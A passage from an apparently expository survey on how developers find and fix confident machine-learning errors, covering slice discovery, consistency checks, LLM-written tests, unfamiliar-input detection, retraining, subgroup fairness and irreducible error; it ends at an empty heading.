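A group of errors is only useful if someone can say what it shows. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this for a network that detected objects such as giraffes and broccoli in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, with the network's errors marked, and wrote down where it seemed to do badly. None of the errors had been planted. The researchers then collected photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of that object in general.

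| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Errors chosen at random | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more planted blind spots than Domino in the earlier tests, so a tool that does well on those tests may not help people.

Johnson and colleagues found no link between whether most of a group's members fit one description and whether the group revealed a real weakness, although developers of slice discovery tools had often assumed one. Students' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on the two tools. The three students who looked at each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

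A tool that selects for errors can produce a convincing but misleading group. The reports in Deblinder had the same problem because they described only failures. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people, but a tool that returns only the other 10% would make the model look wrong about all of them. As with Deblinder, one can check for this by testing the group's description on new photographs.

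This check is difficult for rare concepts. Johnson and colleagues could test only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each of the others. The study therefore gives little evidence about the rarest concepts that students described.

*ESCAPE*, by Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023), gives people more ways to explore a model's errors. It places images on a map with similar ones close together, and users can filter them by confidence to see only the unknown unknowns. They can, for example, compare misclassified cats with correctly classified dogs, mark a suspicious detail such as a patch of grass, and measure how strongly the model associates it with each class.

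Twenty-two people with machine learning or statistical experience looked for planted associations in a cat-and-dog classifier. Half used ESCAPE, and half used a table of the model's errors and a list of images. Eight of the 11 ESCAPE users noticed that the model associated cages with cats, compared with two of the 11 others. Seven ESCAPE users and one of the others noticed that it associated grass with dogs. Only one of the 22 people noticed the link between red or pink objects and cats, and only one noticed the link between blue clothing or sky and dogs. These two associations were the weakest and appeared least often. Ahn and colleagues reported a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39 for people's discoveries, so people were usually right about what they reported but missed most of the associations.

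The names people gave could also be too narrow. The images the model most strongly associated with "cage" included tiles, leashes and floor rugs, which suggests that it had learned to respond to stripes and grids in general. Adding more photographs of dogs in cages might therefore fix only part of the problem.

All of these tools need enough labelled examples of a failure to form a group. Like the searches of a pool, they cannot find a concept that is missing from the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues acknowledge that Domino could give developers a false sense of security when it misses an important slice.

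### Consistency checks written by hand

Developers can sometimes catch errors without any labels, because certain outputs cannot all be right. If a car appears in one frame of a video, disappears in the next and then reappears, the model has probably missed it in the middle frame. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such observations into short programs that run alongside a model. They wrote checks for these situations, among others:

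- Three detected vehicles overlap in a way that real vehicles could not.
- A self-driving car's camera and its laser scanner disagree about where vehicles are.
- A heart-rhythm classifier switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds, although medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose the condition.

Each check took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers inspected 50 alarms from each check and found that 88–100% pointed to real model errors. Even if all 50 alarms were correct, the check's true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6%, but that is far better than most searches for errors achieve.

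The checks also caught unknown unknowns. For the video checks, Kang and colleagues ranked the errors by confidence and compared the top ten with all the model's detections. Some were at about the 94th percentile, so a reviewer who started with the least confident detections would have reached them near the end. (A missed car has no confidence score of its own, so for flickering cars they used the average score from the neighbouring frames.)

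A check can only catch errors that break its rule. A check for objects that flicker in and out of a video won't catch a car that the model misses in every frame, and a check for consistent labels won't catch an airplane that the model labels "bird" throughout. When two sensors disagree, the check shows that at least one is wrong but not which. Developers must also know enough about the subject to think of a rule, which is much easier for traffic than for film reviews.

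### Language models that write and run tests

Slice discovery only searches the examples a developer already has. A language model can write new ones, and *ProEval* uses one to find questions that another model will get wrong. More recent systems also try to determine what the failures have in common and whether they are real.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions from an existing test and has a language model write more. The system alternates between having the model write questions on topics unlike those already covered and having it make small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name. It chooses which earlier question to build on much as the bandit from Lakkaraju and colleagues chooses between groups. The model writing the questions can search the web and run code to establish the correct answer.

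ProbeLLM then groups the failures using both the question and a description of the mistake, so two arithmetic slips can end up together even if one question is about history and the other about cooking. A language model summarises each group after seeing typical failures and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help it avoid the "zebras with people" mistake by showing where the failures stop.

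When the search started from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 38% of the generated questions wrong, Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68% and the small Llama 3.1 8B 86%. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The percentages depend partly on how well the search targeted each model's weaknesses, so they are much higher than the error rates an ordinary user would see.

Wrong reference answers can make such a search misleading, and the problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose 5% of the generated questions have a wrong reference answer and the model is wrong on 5% of all questions. About half of the recorded failures will then be correct answers that were marked wrong. If the model is wrong on only 1% of the questions, that share rises to about 83%. ProbeLLM reduces this risk by using only questions with a checkable answer, but this excludes many of the tasks people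 give language models.

Tests are harder to build for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as editing code or filling in a spreadsheet. An agent may fail a test because the task is impossible or the checking program is faulty. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts a generated task only if a reference solution passes the check, doing nothing fails it, and a separate AI reviewer finds no shortcuts or missing requirements. The reviewer caught invalid tasks that had passed the first two checks.

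When an agent fails a task, ProbeAgent proposes a cause and tests it. Suppose the agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report. ProbeAgent builds "sibling" tasks that also require a saved file but differ in other ways, such as using a database instead of a spreadsheet. If there are at least three siblings and the same mistake appears in two-thirds or more of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's behaviour. If the mistake appears in none, ProbeAgent treats it as specific to the original task.

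This is a better test of an explanation than most slice discovery tools offer, but it is lenient because a sibling counts if the mistake occurs in any of its three runs. If an agent makes a mistake in 30% of its runs, independently each time, the mistake has a 66% chance of appearing at least once in three runs and about a 73% chance of passing the two-thirds test on three siblings. "Agent behaviour" here therefore means a mistake that recurs but may be absent from most runs.

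Huang, Ma and their colleagues tested 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent, including some with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. They collected 1,244 failures in 347 generated environments and produced 536 descriptions of what went wrong. In one, an agent keeps planning a step without taking it. In another, it continues its research until the run ends and never creates the required file. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures but rejected only 83.3% of similar descriptions that did not apply, so some descriptions may be hard to tell apart. Many of the patterns also have little support, since there were only about 2.3 failures per description.

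Neither system needs people during the search, but both use a lot of computing. Testing one explanation with ProbeAgent takes at least three new tasks, or nine agent runs at three per task, and language models must also build, review and judge them. Both systems are also limited by what the test writer can think of. Image generators and web search could help the test writer cover rare concepts, but it cannot deliberately write a test about something it has never encountered.

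### Flagging unfamiliar inputs during use

The third family of tools works after deployment. Open-set recognition is the task of assigning each input to one of the classes in the training data, or labelling it "unknown" if it belongs to none of them. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang et al., 2025) describes the most popular method as a simple confidence threshold. Developers find the lowest confidence the classifier gives to data from the known classes, and the system rejects any input that scores lower.

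This rule is fragile even without confident errors. In a classifier with three classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.33. If a single blurred zebra image in the developers' data has a confidence of 0.35, the threshold drops to 0.35 and the system rejects almost nothing. A higher threshold would reject more uncertain inputs, but it would have to exceed 0.999 to reject the airplane image that Han and colleagues' classifier labeled a bird.

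Many detectors therefore ignore the probabilities and measure how far an input is from the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the fact that some features vary more than others. If h is the list of the network's internal features for an input, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together within classes, the squared distance to the nearest class is

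D²(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 4, and the average bird is at (0, 0). An input at (4, 0) has a squared distance of 16/1 = 16 from the average bird. An input at (0, 4) has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4, because birds vary more in the second feature. With two features, the training birds have an average squared distance of about 2. If no other class is nearer, a squared-distance threshold of 9 would flag the first input and accept the second.

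If a photograph of an airplane ends up at (0.5, 1), its squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so by this measure it is more typical of birds than most birds are. No threshold can reject it without also rejecting most birds. Zhao and colleagues identify this overlap as the main cause of overconfidence in open-set recognition, and note that it also makes methods based on clusters or typical examples of each class fail.

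Their own method makes small random changes to the network's parameters several times, then compares the average new prediction with the original. In their data, the average shifted more for known classes than for unknown ones, so the method flags inputs with small shifts. They suggest that the changes disrupt learned patterns in a consistent direction, while the fluctuations for unfamiliar inputs cancel out. But when known and unknown classes overlapped, so did the shifts. The researchers therefore added two more classifiers, which learn from the inputs already flagged as unknown and then sort the less obvious cases.

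The full method beat existing ones on most measures across three datasets, in which the researchers treated half of the classes as unknown. But they chose its settings using validation data that included a fifth of the examples from those "unknown" classes. A developer would not have examples of a truly unknown class, so the method may perform worse in practice.

### Combining several signals

Since each score misses some inputs, a detector might do better with several. *Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) combines eight scores in a system called SPECTRE-G2. They include the Mahalanobis distance, the disagreement among five networks, and the output of a classifier trained to separate real data from random noise. Ray uses "unknown unknowns" to mean inputs that violate what a model has learned, no matter how confident the model is.

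The system needs examples of unfamiliar data to choose among its eight signals, so it makes artificial ones by adding noise and by extrapolating beyond pairs of training examples. If the best signal separates these from normal data with an AUC of at least 0.72, the system uses that signal alone. Otherwise, it averages the best two.

The table shows the method's AUC and that of its best rival for seven of the 12 kinds of change that Ray tested. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

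| Change from the training data | SPECTRE-G2 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| New type of object in a simple grid game | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Changed rewards in the same game | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Blurred photographs | 0.824 | 0.800 |
| Photographs with inverted brightness | 0.734 | 0.733 |
| Red tint on photographs from some classes | 0.540 | 0.518 |
| Hidden family wealth that affects income | 0.525 | 0.524 |
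| Changed link between education and income | 0.513 | 0.503 |

SPECTRE-G2 had the highest AUC on 11 of the 12, but usually by very little. The main benefit of combining signals is that a user doesn't have to know in advance which one will work. For example, the Mahalanobis distance was nearly as good as SPECTRE-G2 on the grid game but much worse on blurred photographs (AUC 0.670).

Better signals would not fix the near-chance results on income. Ray changed the link between education and income by flipping some people's income labels and leaving their other details alone. The inputs were no different from ordinary ones, so a detector that examines only inputs had nothing to find. The same would happen with words such as "predictable" when a classifier moves from electronics reviews to book reviews. Unfamiliar-input detectors can warn of new kinds of input, but they cannot detect when the correct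 answer for a familiar input has changed.

### Extracting a hidden class from deployment data

The detectors above judge each input separately. Abrahao and colleagues instead look at a batch of unlabelled deployment data, which may contain many examples of the same missing class. Their method, Random Test Sampling and Cross-Validation, works with almost any classifier and needs no oracle:

1. Take a random sample of deployment data and give every item in it the same made-up label, such as "new".
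2. Add the sample to the training data, so that a classifier for cats and dogs now has the classes "cat", "dog" and "new".
3. Split this combined data into parts. Predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others.
4. Keep the items from the sample that the classifier still labels "new", and retrain with them as an extra class.

The "new" class initially contains cats, dogs and anything else in the sample. A cat should move to "cat", because the training cats form a much tighter group than the mixed sample does. A horse should stay in "new", because it fits neither "cat" nor "dog" and resembles the other horses in the sample.

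A simplified calculation shows when this works. If horses are 5% of the sample, a particular horse's features are at least 0.05 times as likely under "new" as under a class of horses alone. The horse therefore stays in "new" if its features are more than 20 times as likely for a horse as for a cat or a dog. If horses are only 0.5% of the sample, the ratio has to be about 200, so a rarer hidden class must differ more from the known classes to stay in "new".

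On seven datasets of tables and images, the method narrowed performance gaps of up to 41% caused by hidden classes. A small sample may contain too few horses, while a large one may represent cats so well that some of them stay in "new". The method also puts all the hidden classes under one label, so a person still has to look at the items and decide whether they are horses, several different animals or bad photographs.

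### A concept missing from both datasets

These approaches differ most clearly when a concept is missing from both the training data and the labelled test data. Suppose the developers of the classifier for zebras, birds and trains have no photographs of airplanes. The test results look excellent, but after release people submit photographs of airplanes, and the classifier confidently labels them "bird".

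| Approach | What happens with the airplanes |
|---|---|
| Slice discovery, including ESCAPE | Finds nothing, because the labelled data contains no airplane errors |
| Consistency checks | Raise an alarm only if a rule happens to apply, such as a limit on the size of a bird |
| Machine-written tests | Can find the problem before release if the test writer suggests airplanes and can obtain pictures of them |
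| Unfamiliar-input detector | Flags airplanes as they arrive, except those whose features resemble a bird's |
| Extraction from deployment data | Can find them once enough have arrived, if they are sufficiently unlike birds |

Only the tests written by language models have a good chance of exposing the problem before it affects anyone, because these models have learned about far more things than these three classes. That advantage disappears if the concept is also new to the language model. A model trained before 2020 could not have suggested COVID-19 as a missing diagnosis. An unfamiliar-input detector does not need a name for the disease, but it might have missed many cases because they resembled other kinds of pneumonia.

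Developers can make up for some of this by labelling a random sample of deployment data. If 1% of submitted photographs show airplanes, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. One airplane classified as "bird" is too little for slice discovery, but a person who sees it can name the missing concept and search for more airplanes.

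## Retraining on the errors that were found

The obvious next step after finding a model's confident errors is to label them correctly, add them to the training data and retrain the model. Attenberg and colleagues warned that this could backfire, because oversampling the cases where a model makes big mistakes "can be catastrophic for learning". Their example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose five points lie exactly on the line y = x, at x = 1 to 5, and a sixth point has x = 5 and y = 0. The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 0.69. If the sixth point is included ten times because the line missed it so badly, the slope falls to 0.18, and the line fits the other five points much worse.

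They also gave boosting as a counterexample. It trains a series of simple classifiers, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, if a classifier gets a share ε of the examples wrong, their weight rises by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε compared with the rest. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 9, so in the next round the wrong tenth counts as much as the other nine-tenths. This works well partly because the earlier classifiers keep their votes, so a classifier trained on hard cases adds to them instead of replacing them. But AdaBoost can do badly when many labels are wrong, since it puts more and more weight on the mislabeled examples.

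Giving errors extra weight in retraining should help if the labels are right and the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. The web pages collected in Beat the Machine did follow patterns, but Attenberg and colleagues left retraining on them to later work.

### Restoring three missing classes

Han and colleagues trained the classifier that labelled an airplane "bird" in an experiment where they repeatedly selected photographs with suspicious predictions, added them to the training data and retrained. They used photographs of airplanes, birds, clocks, giraffes, trains and zebras. The first training set had about 330 photographs each of birds, trains and zebras, and none of the other three classes. The test set had about 1,000 photographs from all six classes, so the classifier was bound to get about half of them wrong.

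Han and colleagues chose which photographs to add by comparing two measures of similarity. The first uses the features that a pretrained network computes from the pixels. The second uses captions written by five people. Software extracts the nouns from these captions and merges synonyms such as "airplane" and "aeroplane". For each prediction with a confidence of at least 0.65, the method lists the 100 most similar photographs by each measure. For a photograph of an airplane against a clear sky, the first list might contain mostly birds and the second mostly airplanes. This disagreement suggests that the classifier is missing something that people notice.

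The score for how well the lists agree is called rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d.

Here A_d is the share of the first d photographs that the two lists have in common, and p, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the top of the list counts. For the lists A, B, C and B, A, D, the first three values of A_d are 0, 1 and 2/3. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. In each round, the researchers added the 100 photographs with the lowest scores, labelled each with the most common noun in its captions, and retrained.

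The experiment had two versions. Pick3 adds only photographs from the three missing classes, so someone has to know which classes are missing. Pick6 adds photographs from any of the six classes. The results given here are for Pick3.

| Round | Accuracy | Errors on the missing classes | Errors on the original classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 529 of 529 | 29 of 508 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 410 of 502 | 28 of 485 |
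| 3 | 0.69 | 262 of 486 | 39 of 492 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 130 of 501 | 35 of 488 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 106 of 516 | 47 of 515 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 95 of 520 | 59 of 526 |

Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by the fifth round, after about 400 additions, and then levelled off. Pick6 took ten rounds to reach 0.82. With either version, F1 for the missing classes reached about 0.8 once the training data had 100 photographs of each class, and improved little beyond 200. A network trained from scratch would probably need more photographs.

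By round nine, the classifier still got 18% of the photographs from the once-missing classes wrong. Many of the photographs show cluttered scenes, and some of these errors may remain however many examples are added.

The error rate on the original classes (birds, trains and zebras) roughly doubled, from 5.7% to 11.2%. Some increase was to be expected, because a classifier without an airplane class cannot mistake a bird for an airplane. Pick6 also added new examples of the original classes, and its error rate on them still rose to 11.7% by its last round, so a shortage of such examples was probably not the main cause. Total errors fell from 558 to 154, so retraining helped anyone who cares equally about all six classes. The original classifier was better for anyone who only wanted to recognise the original three.

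### Errors that lose their confidence

Retraining also lowered the model's confidence in its remaining errors on the missing classes. In the first round, these errors had an average confidence of 0.785, compared with 0.678 for errors on the original classes. Their average confidence dropped significantly over the next two rounds. The difference in confidence between the two kinds of error was no longer statistically significant by round two with Pick3 and by round nine with Pick6. Many unknown unknowns had become known unknowns, which an ordinary check of low-confidence predictions can catch.

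The softmax example, in which a photograph of an airplane got a score of 6 for "bird" and a confidence of 0.991, shows how this can happen. Suppose retraining adds an airplane class, but the classifier has seen few examples and gives this photograph an airplane score of only 5.5. "Bird" still wins, but its probability falls to 0.62, below the threshold of 0.65. The answer is as wrong as before, but now a person will look at it. (Han and colleagues used a support vector machine, which computes its scores differently, but a new class can take probability from the old ones there too.)

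Retraining did not turn every error into a known unknown. In the first round, the errors on the original classes had a median confidence of 0.649, almost exactly the threshold. If the later errors had similar confidence, about half would still have passed as confident. Confidence in correct predictions also fell for the first few rounds before it recovered, so an organisation with a fixed threshold would have sent more of them for review during that time.

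### How much the selection method helped

Adding the missing classes produced the improvement, but it is less clear that the selection method contributed much. Of the first 100 photographs that Pick6 chose, 55 came from the missing classes, which made up 51% of the test set. A random draw of 100 from the whole set could easily have included as many. This comparison may slightly understate Pick6's performance, because Pick6 could choose only among confident predictions, where the missing classes may have been less common. Han and colleagues did not compare Pick6 with random selection.

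The method also needs far more human work than 100 labels per round. The captions came from an existing dataset and replaced live crowd work. In practice, an organisation would have to pay people to describe about 1,000 photographs before the method could choose its first 100. Those descriptions usually name the main object, so software could find most of the errors just by comparing them with the classifier's labels.

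The comparison between Pick6 and earlier searches is uneven, because the bandit and the coverage search need labels only for the photographs they check. Pick6 found more unknown unknowns than either of them. But with up to about 500 photographs added, retraining on the coverage search's choices gave a better average F1, because those choices were spread more evenly over the three missing classes. When few photographs were added, the variety of errors found therefore mattered more than the number, which supports Bansal and Weld's case for coverage.

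### Writing examples for a blind spot

Relabelling can only repair errors already found, so when Lippmann and colleagues had people and GPT-3.5 Turbo write new examples, they aimed some of them at blind spots nobody had found yet. They compared this with adding the known errors to the training data under their correct labels. Each method added examples equal to 2% of the training set.

Relabelling reduced the number of confident errors by an average of 8%, calculated from the reported counts, about a third of the reduction from the written examples. With the written examples, accuracy on unaltered text stayed within a percentage point of the original. Relabelling occasionally did worse, and in one case accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The study did not separate the examples aimed at known blind spots from those aimed at new ones, so it is unclear which helped more.

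In a preliminary test, the researchers created known gaps in a set of film reviews by removing every review that contained any of several hundred positive or negative words. They trained a simple network on the remaining reviews, about a tenth of the data, and another on a random tenth for comparison. They then wrote accurate descriptions of the gaps, had ChatGPT write reviews to fit them, and retrained. The table shows the number of confident errors on reviews that software had altered to fool the network.

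| Original training data | Before retraining | After retraining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |
| A random tenth | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
| No reviews with the chosen positive words | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
| No reviews with the chosen negative words | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| No reviews with a mixture of both | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |

Confident errors fell most in the networks with a planted gap, which is good evidence that targeting works when the description of the gap is right. But the researchers had planted the gaps themselves, so the test does not show that anyone could have worked out the descriptions from the errors. Confident errors also fell by 55% in the network with no planted gap, which suggests that the new reviews had some effect besides filling gaps.

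Most of the errors remained after retraining. The software changed the networks' answers almost as often as before, and accuracy on unaltered reviews changed by less than a point. But far fewer of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.65, so retraining had mostly turned unknown unknowns into known unknowns, as in the image experiment. This helps if people review low-confidence predictions, but not if a system acts on every prediction. The main study's confidence plots show a similar shift, but they cover only wrong answers, so they don't show whether the classifiers also became less confident when they were right.

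### Training on questions written to fool a model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether examples that people produce to fool a model, as in Beat the Machine, make good training data. They randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to three groups that wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong. The study cost about $50,000.

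The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random selection of the same workers' questions, including ones that had not fooled BERT. The third contained ordinary questions about the same passages. The table shows the percentage of questions that a third model, RoBERTa, answered exactly right after training on each set.

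| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random selection of attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on questions written to fool a model helped on tests written the same way, including DROP, whose question writers also had to beat a model. On most other tests, it gave worse results than training on ordinary questions. For BERT itself, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 datasets from outside the study.

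The attempts that fooled the model were usually worse training data than a random selection of attempts by the same people. This supports the warning from Attenberg and colleagues, because the two sets differ in that one contains only errors. The incentive to fool the model also changed what people asked about. Among 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 among the same number of questions that fooled BERT, probably because BERT was good at dates and names. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model fewer examples of the questions most people ask.

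The differences were smaller when the models trained on the new questions together with the original 23,100, but the new questions could still lower scores. RoBERTa scored 39.7% on SearchQA when trained on the original questions alone, 36.0% with ordinary questions added, and 28.2% with questions added that had fooled BERT.

Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions in a single round, with models that did not change. Running more rounds and retraining the model between them might give better results, because workers would have to look for a new error whenever the model learned from the last one. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not. One group wrote without a model, while the other two tried to write statements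 that a model would misclassify. The model stayed the same for one of these groups, and the researchers retrained it after every round for the other. Each of the three groups wrote 550 statements per round.

For the test, experts wrote about 1,000 statements on the same ten paragraphs without trying to fool a model. In the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. After that, their benefit levelled off, while statements aimed at the changing model continued to help. By round 20, the model trained on statements aimed at the changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Each of these statements cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but they were more varied, and their wording was less likely to give away the answer.

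Twenty rounds of trying to fool a model improved its answers to ordinary statements about the same ten paragraphs, but not about other texts. On two established tests with different material, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model the project started with. Even on the ten paragraphs, the best model was 84.4% accurate after about 700 training examples per paragraph, compared with 93.2% for people. These language models date from 2018 to 2020, and larger ones may generalise better from the same examples.

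### Repairing rare groups with edited photographs

Image generators have since made it possible to create pictures of a rare group instead of collecting them. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups that make up less than 5% of the data and on which the model does worse than average. An image generator then edits real training photographs to add the rare feature, such as red hair, while keeping the outlines and the label. A vision–language model discards images in which the edit failed, for example because the background turned red instead of the hair. Generating 1,000 images takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

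One task was to train a model on 80,000 photographs to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick. The researchers added edited photographs of people with red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. For ResNet, adding 1,000 of these raised overall accuracy from 90.68% to 91.69%, and adding 10,000 raised it only slightly further, to 91.71%. The number of failing groups fell from 10 to 4. On a second task, recognising ten kinds of object, targeting pink and fabric objects reduced the number of failing groups from 13 to 7.

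The gains for individual groups can amount to very few photographs. After retraining with 10,000 added images, ResNet correctly classified 567 of 621 red-haired people, up from 559. Xu and colleagues used the same photographs to identify the failing groups and measure the improvement. A group that scores badly partly by chance will tend to score better after any retraining, so some of the improvement may not be due to the new images.

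Rarity alone was a poor reason to add examples. CLIP, one of the other models, did badly on people with yellow hair but not on those with red hair, although both were rare. Adding yellow-haired people raised its accuracy on them by 5.14 points, while adding red-haired people lowered its accuracy on them by 0.81 points. That drop amounts to only about five people and may be chance, but the additions did not help that group.

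### Groups that lose when others gain

A repair can also raise average accuracy while making the model worse for some people. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this with records from intensive care units in 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another one. At one hospital, adding data from any source made the model more accurate overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always less accurate for patients recorded as "Other". At another, adding data improved accuracy overall and for White patients, but accuracy for Black patients and those recorded as "Other" sometimes fell significantly, even when the added data came from the same hospital.

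Tan and colleagues found no significant relationship between a group's accuracy and the increase in its share of the training data. Adding more patients from the group did not reliably help either, nor did choosing hospitals whose patients resembled those in the test. Each test had only 400 patients, so the results for small groups are noisy and a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

One measure did track accuracy. It is the gap between the share of a group that the model predicts will have the outcome and the share that actually does. If ŷ is the prediction and y the true outcome, each 0 or 1, then

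|average of (ŷ − y)| ≤ average of |ŷ − y| = 1 − accuracy.

If 10% of a group has the outcome and the model predicts it for 25%, at least 15% of the predictions must be wrong. A large gap therefore guarantees low accuracy, so some of the correlation between the two was inevitable. New data can cause such a gap if the outcome is more common among the added patients than in the group. Recalibrating the model's scores is a possible repair that needs no new patients. Tan and colleagues got the best results for subgroups by combining added data with recalibration.

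Giving groups different weights in training has similarly mixed effects. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared different ways of dividing the data into groups before applying bias-reduction methods. Some divisions raised overall performance by more than 0.07, while others lowered it by as much as 0.08. Random groups usually made the model worse than ordinary training. Splitting groups more finely rarely did harm, which is useful when developers don't know which attribute causes the errors.

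Extra examples of a group are sometimes crucial and sometimes make no difference. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) argues that this depends on how separate the groups are in the model's internal features. A model that represents two groups in much the same way can learn about both from examples of either, but it may need examples of each if it represents them very differently. Developers could measure this separation before paying for new data, but they usually have only a small sample of a rare concept, and estimates from small samples can be wrong.

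## Errors that more examples cannot remove

Retraining cannot fix an error if the examples lack the information the model needs to get the answer right. For example, two patients with different diseases may have identical records, or the staff who labelled the records may all have missed the same disease. And if a misleading cue predicts the right label in most of the training data, adding more data of the same kind can strengthen the model's reliance on it.

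### Identical records, different diseases

Suppose a health centre has many patients with a cough, shortness of breath and exactly the same entries in their records. Of these patients, 60% have asthma, 30% have pneumonia and 10% have lung cancer. A classifier that sees only the records has to give them all the same answer. The best answer is "asthma", which is wrong for 40% of them. In general, if P(y | x) is the share of cases with input x whose true label is y, the lowest possible error rate for that input is

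1 − max P(y | x), with the maximum taken over all labels y.

The average of this quantity over all inputs is the Bayes error, often called noise. More records do not lower it. With a million records instead of a thousand, we could estimate the 60% more precisely, but the classifier would still answer "asthma" and be wrong for 40% of these patients.

A calibrated classifier would have a confidence of 0.60 in this answer, below the common threshold of 0.65. The errors are therefore known unknowns and would go to a person for checking, though that person would also need information beyond the record to correct them.

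This kind of error is usually called irreducible, but its size depends on the features. If a CT scan identified every case of cancer, the lowest possible error rate for these patients would fall from 40% to 30%. Adding a test that distinguished pneumonia from asthma would reduce it to zero.

### When the right label is missing too

The diagnosis example comes from *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020), but the percentages here are only illustrative. In the paper, community health centres cannot afford CT scanners, so they record patients with lung cancer as having asthma or pneumonia. The training data therefore includes these patients but has no "lung cancer" label.

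If staff record all the cancer patients as asthma cases, the labels are 70% asthma and 30% pneumonia. The classifier's confidence in "asthma" rises to 0.70, above the threshold, but that answer is still right for only 60% of the patients. Testing it on more records would not reveal the problem, because their labels contain the same mistake. Extra data only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure of 70%, from about 9 percentage points with 100 records to 0.9 with 10,000.

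The result is worse for patients whose records strongly suggest one disease. If 90% of the patients with another record have asthma and 10% have cancer, all their labels are "asthma". The classifier's confidence can then approach 1 even though it is wrong about one patient in ten. These errors are unknown unknowns, and more records of the same kind would have the same wrong labels. Paying an oracle to check the predictions would not help either if the oracle is a doctor without a scanner.

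### Buying new features

Zhang, Zhao and Zhou propose exploratory machine learning, a method for finding such hidden classes. It starts when a model still does badly after its developers have tried more data. In the conference version (Zhao, Zhang and Zhou, 2021), the developers also try other algorithms first. If nothing helps, the data may contain a class that the existing features cannot distinguish. The method then searches in three stages for a feature that can.

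It first trains a model that can decline to answer. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and θ, which is less than 0.5, for declining. Answering with confidence c has an expected penalty of 1 − c, so the model should decline whenever c is below 1 − θ. With θ = 0.2, that threshold is 0.8, so the model would decline to diagnose the patients above, whether its confidence was 0.60 or 0.70. Some of the cases it declines belong to a hidden class, but others belong to a known class and are hard to classify with the available features.

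The next stage is to choose a new feature from K candidates, such as different medical tests. The budget B is the number of individual measurements the developers can afford. They cannot use ordinary feature selection, which needs the values of every feature in advance, so they measure the candidates on small samples and drop the worse half after each round. With eight candidate tests and a budget of 2,400 measurements, there are three rounds of 800:

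| Round | Tests remaining | New patients measured per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 |

The developers end up with measurements from 700 patients for the winning test, compared with 300 if they had divided the budget equally. The extra measurements also help train the new model. Under this method, the developers judge each test by the combined penalty for wrong answers and refusals when a model uses that test.

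Finally, the method combines the two models in a cascade. The original model keeps the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to the model with the new feature. Cases that remain doubtful can go through further rounds until a person recognises that they form a new class.

### Results on handwritten digits

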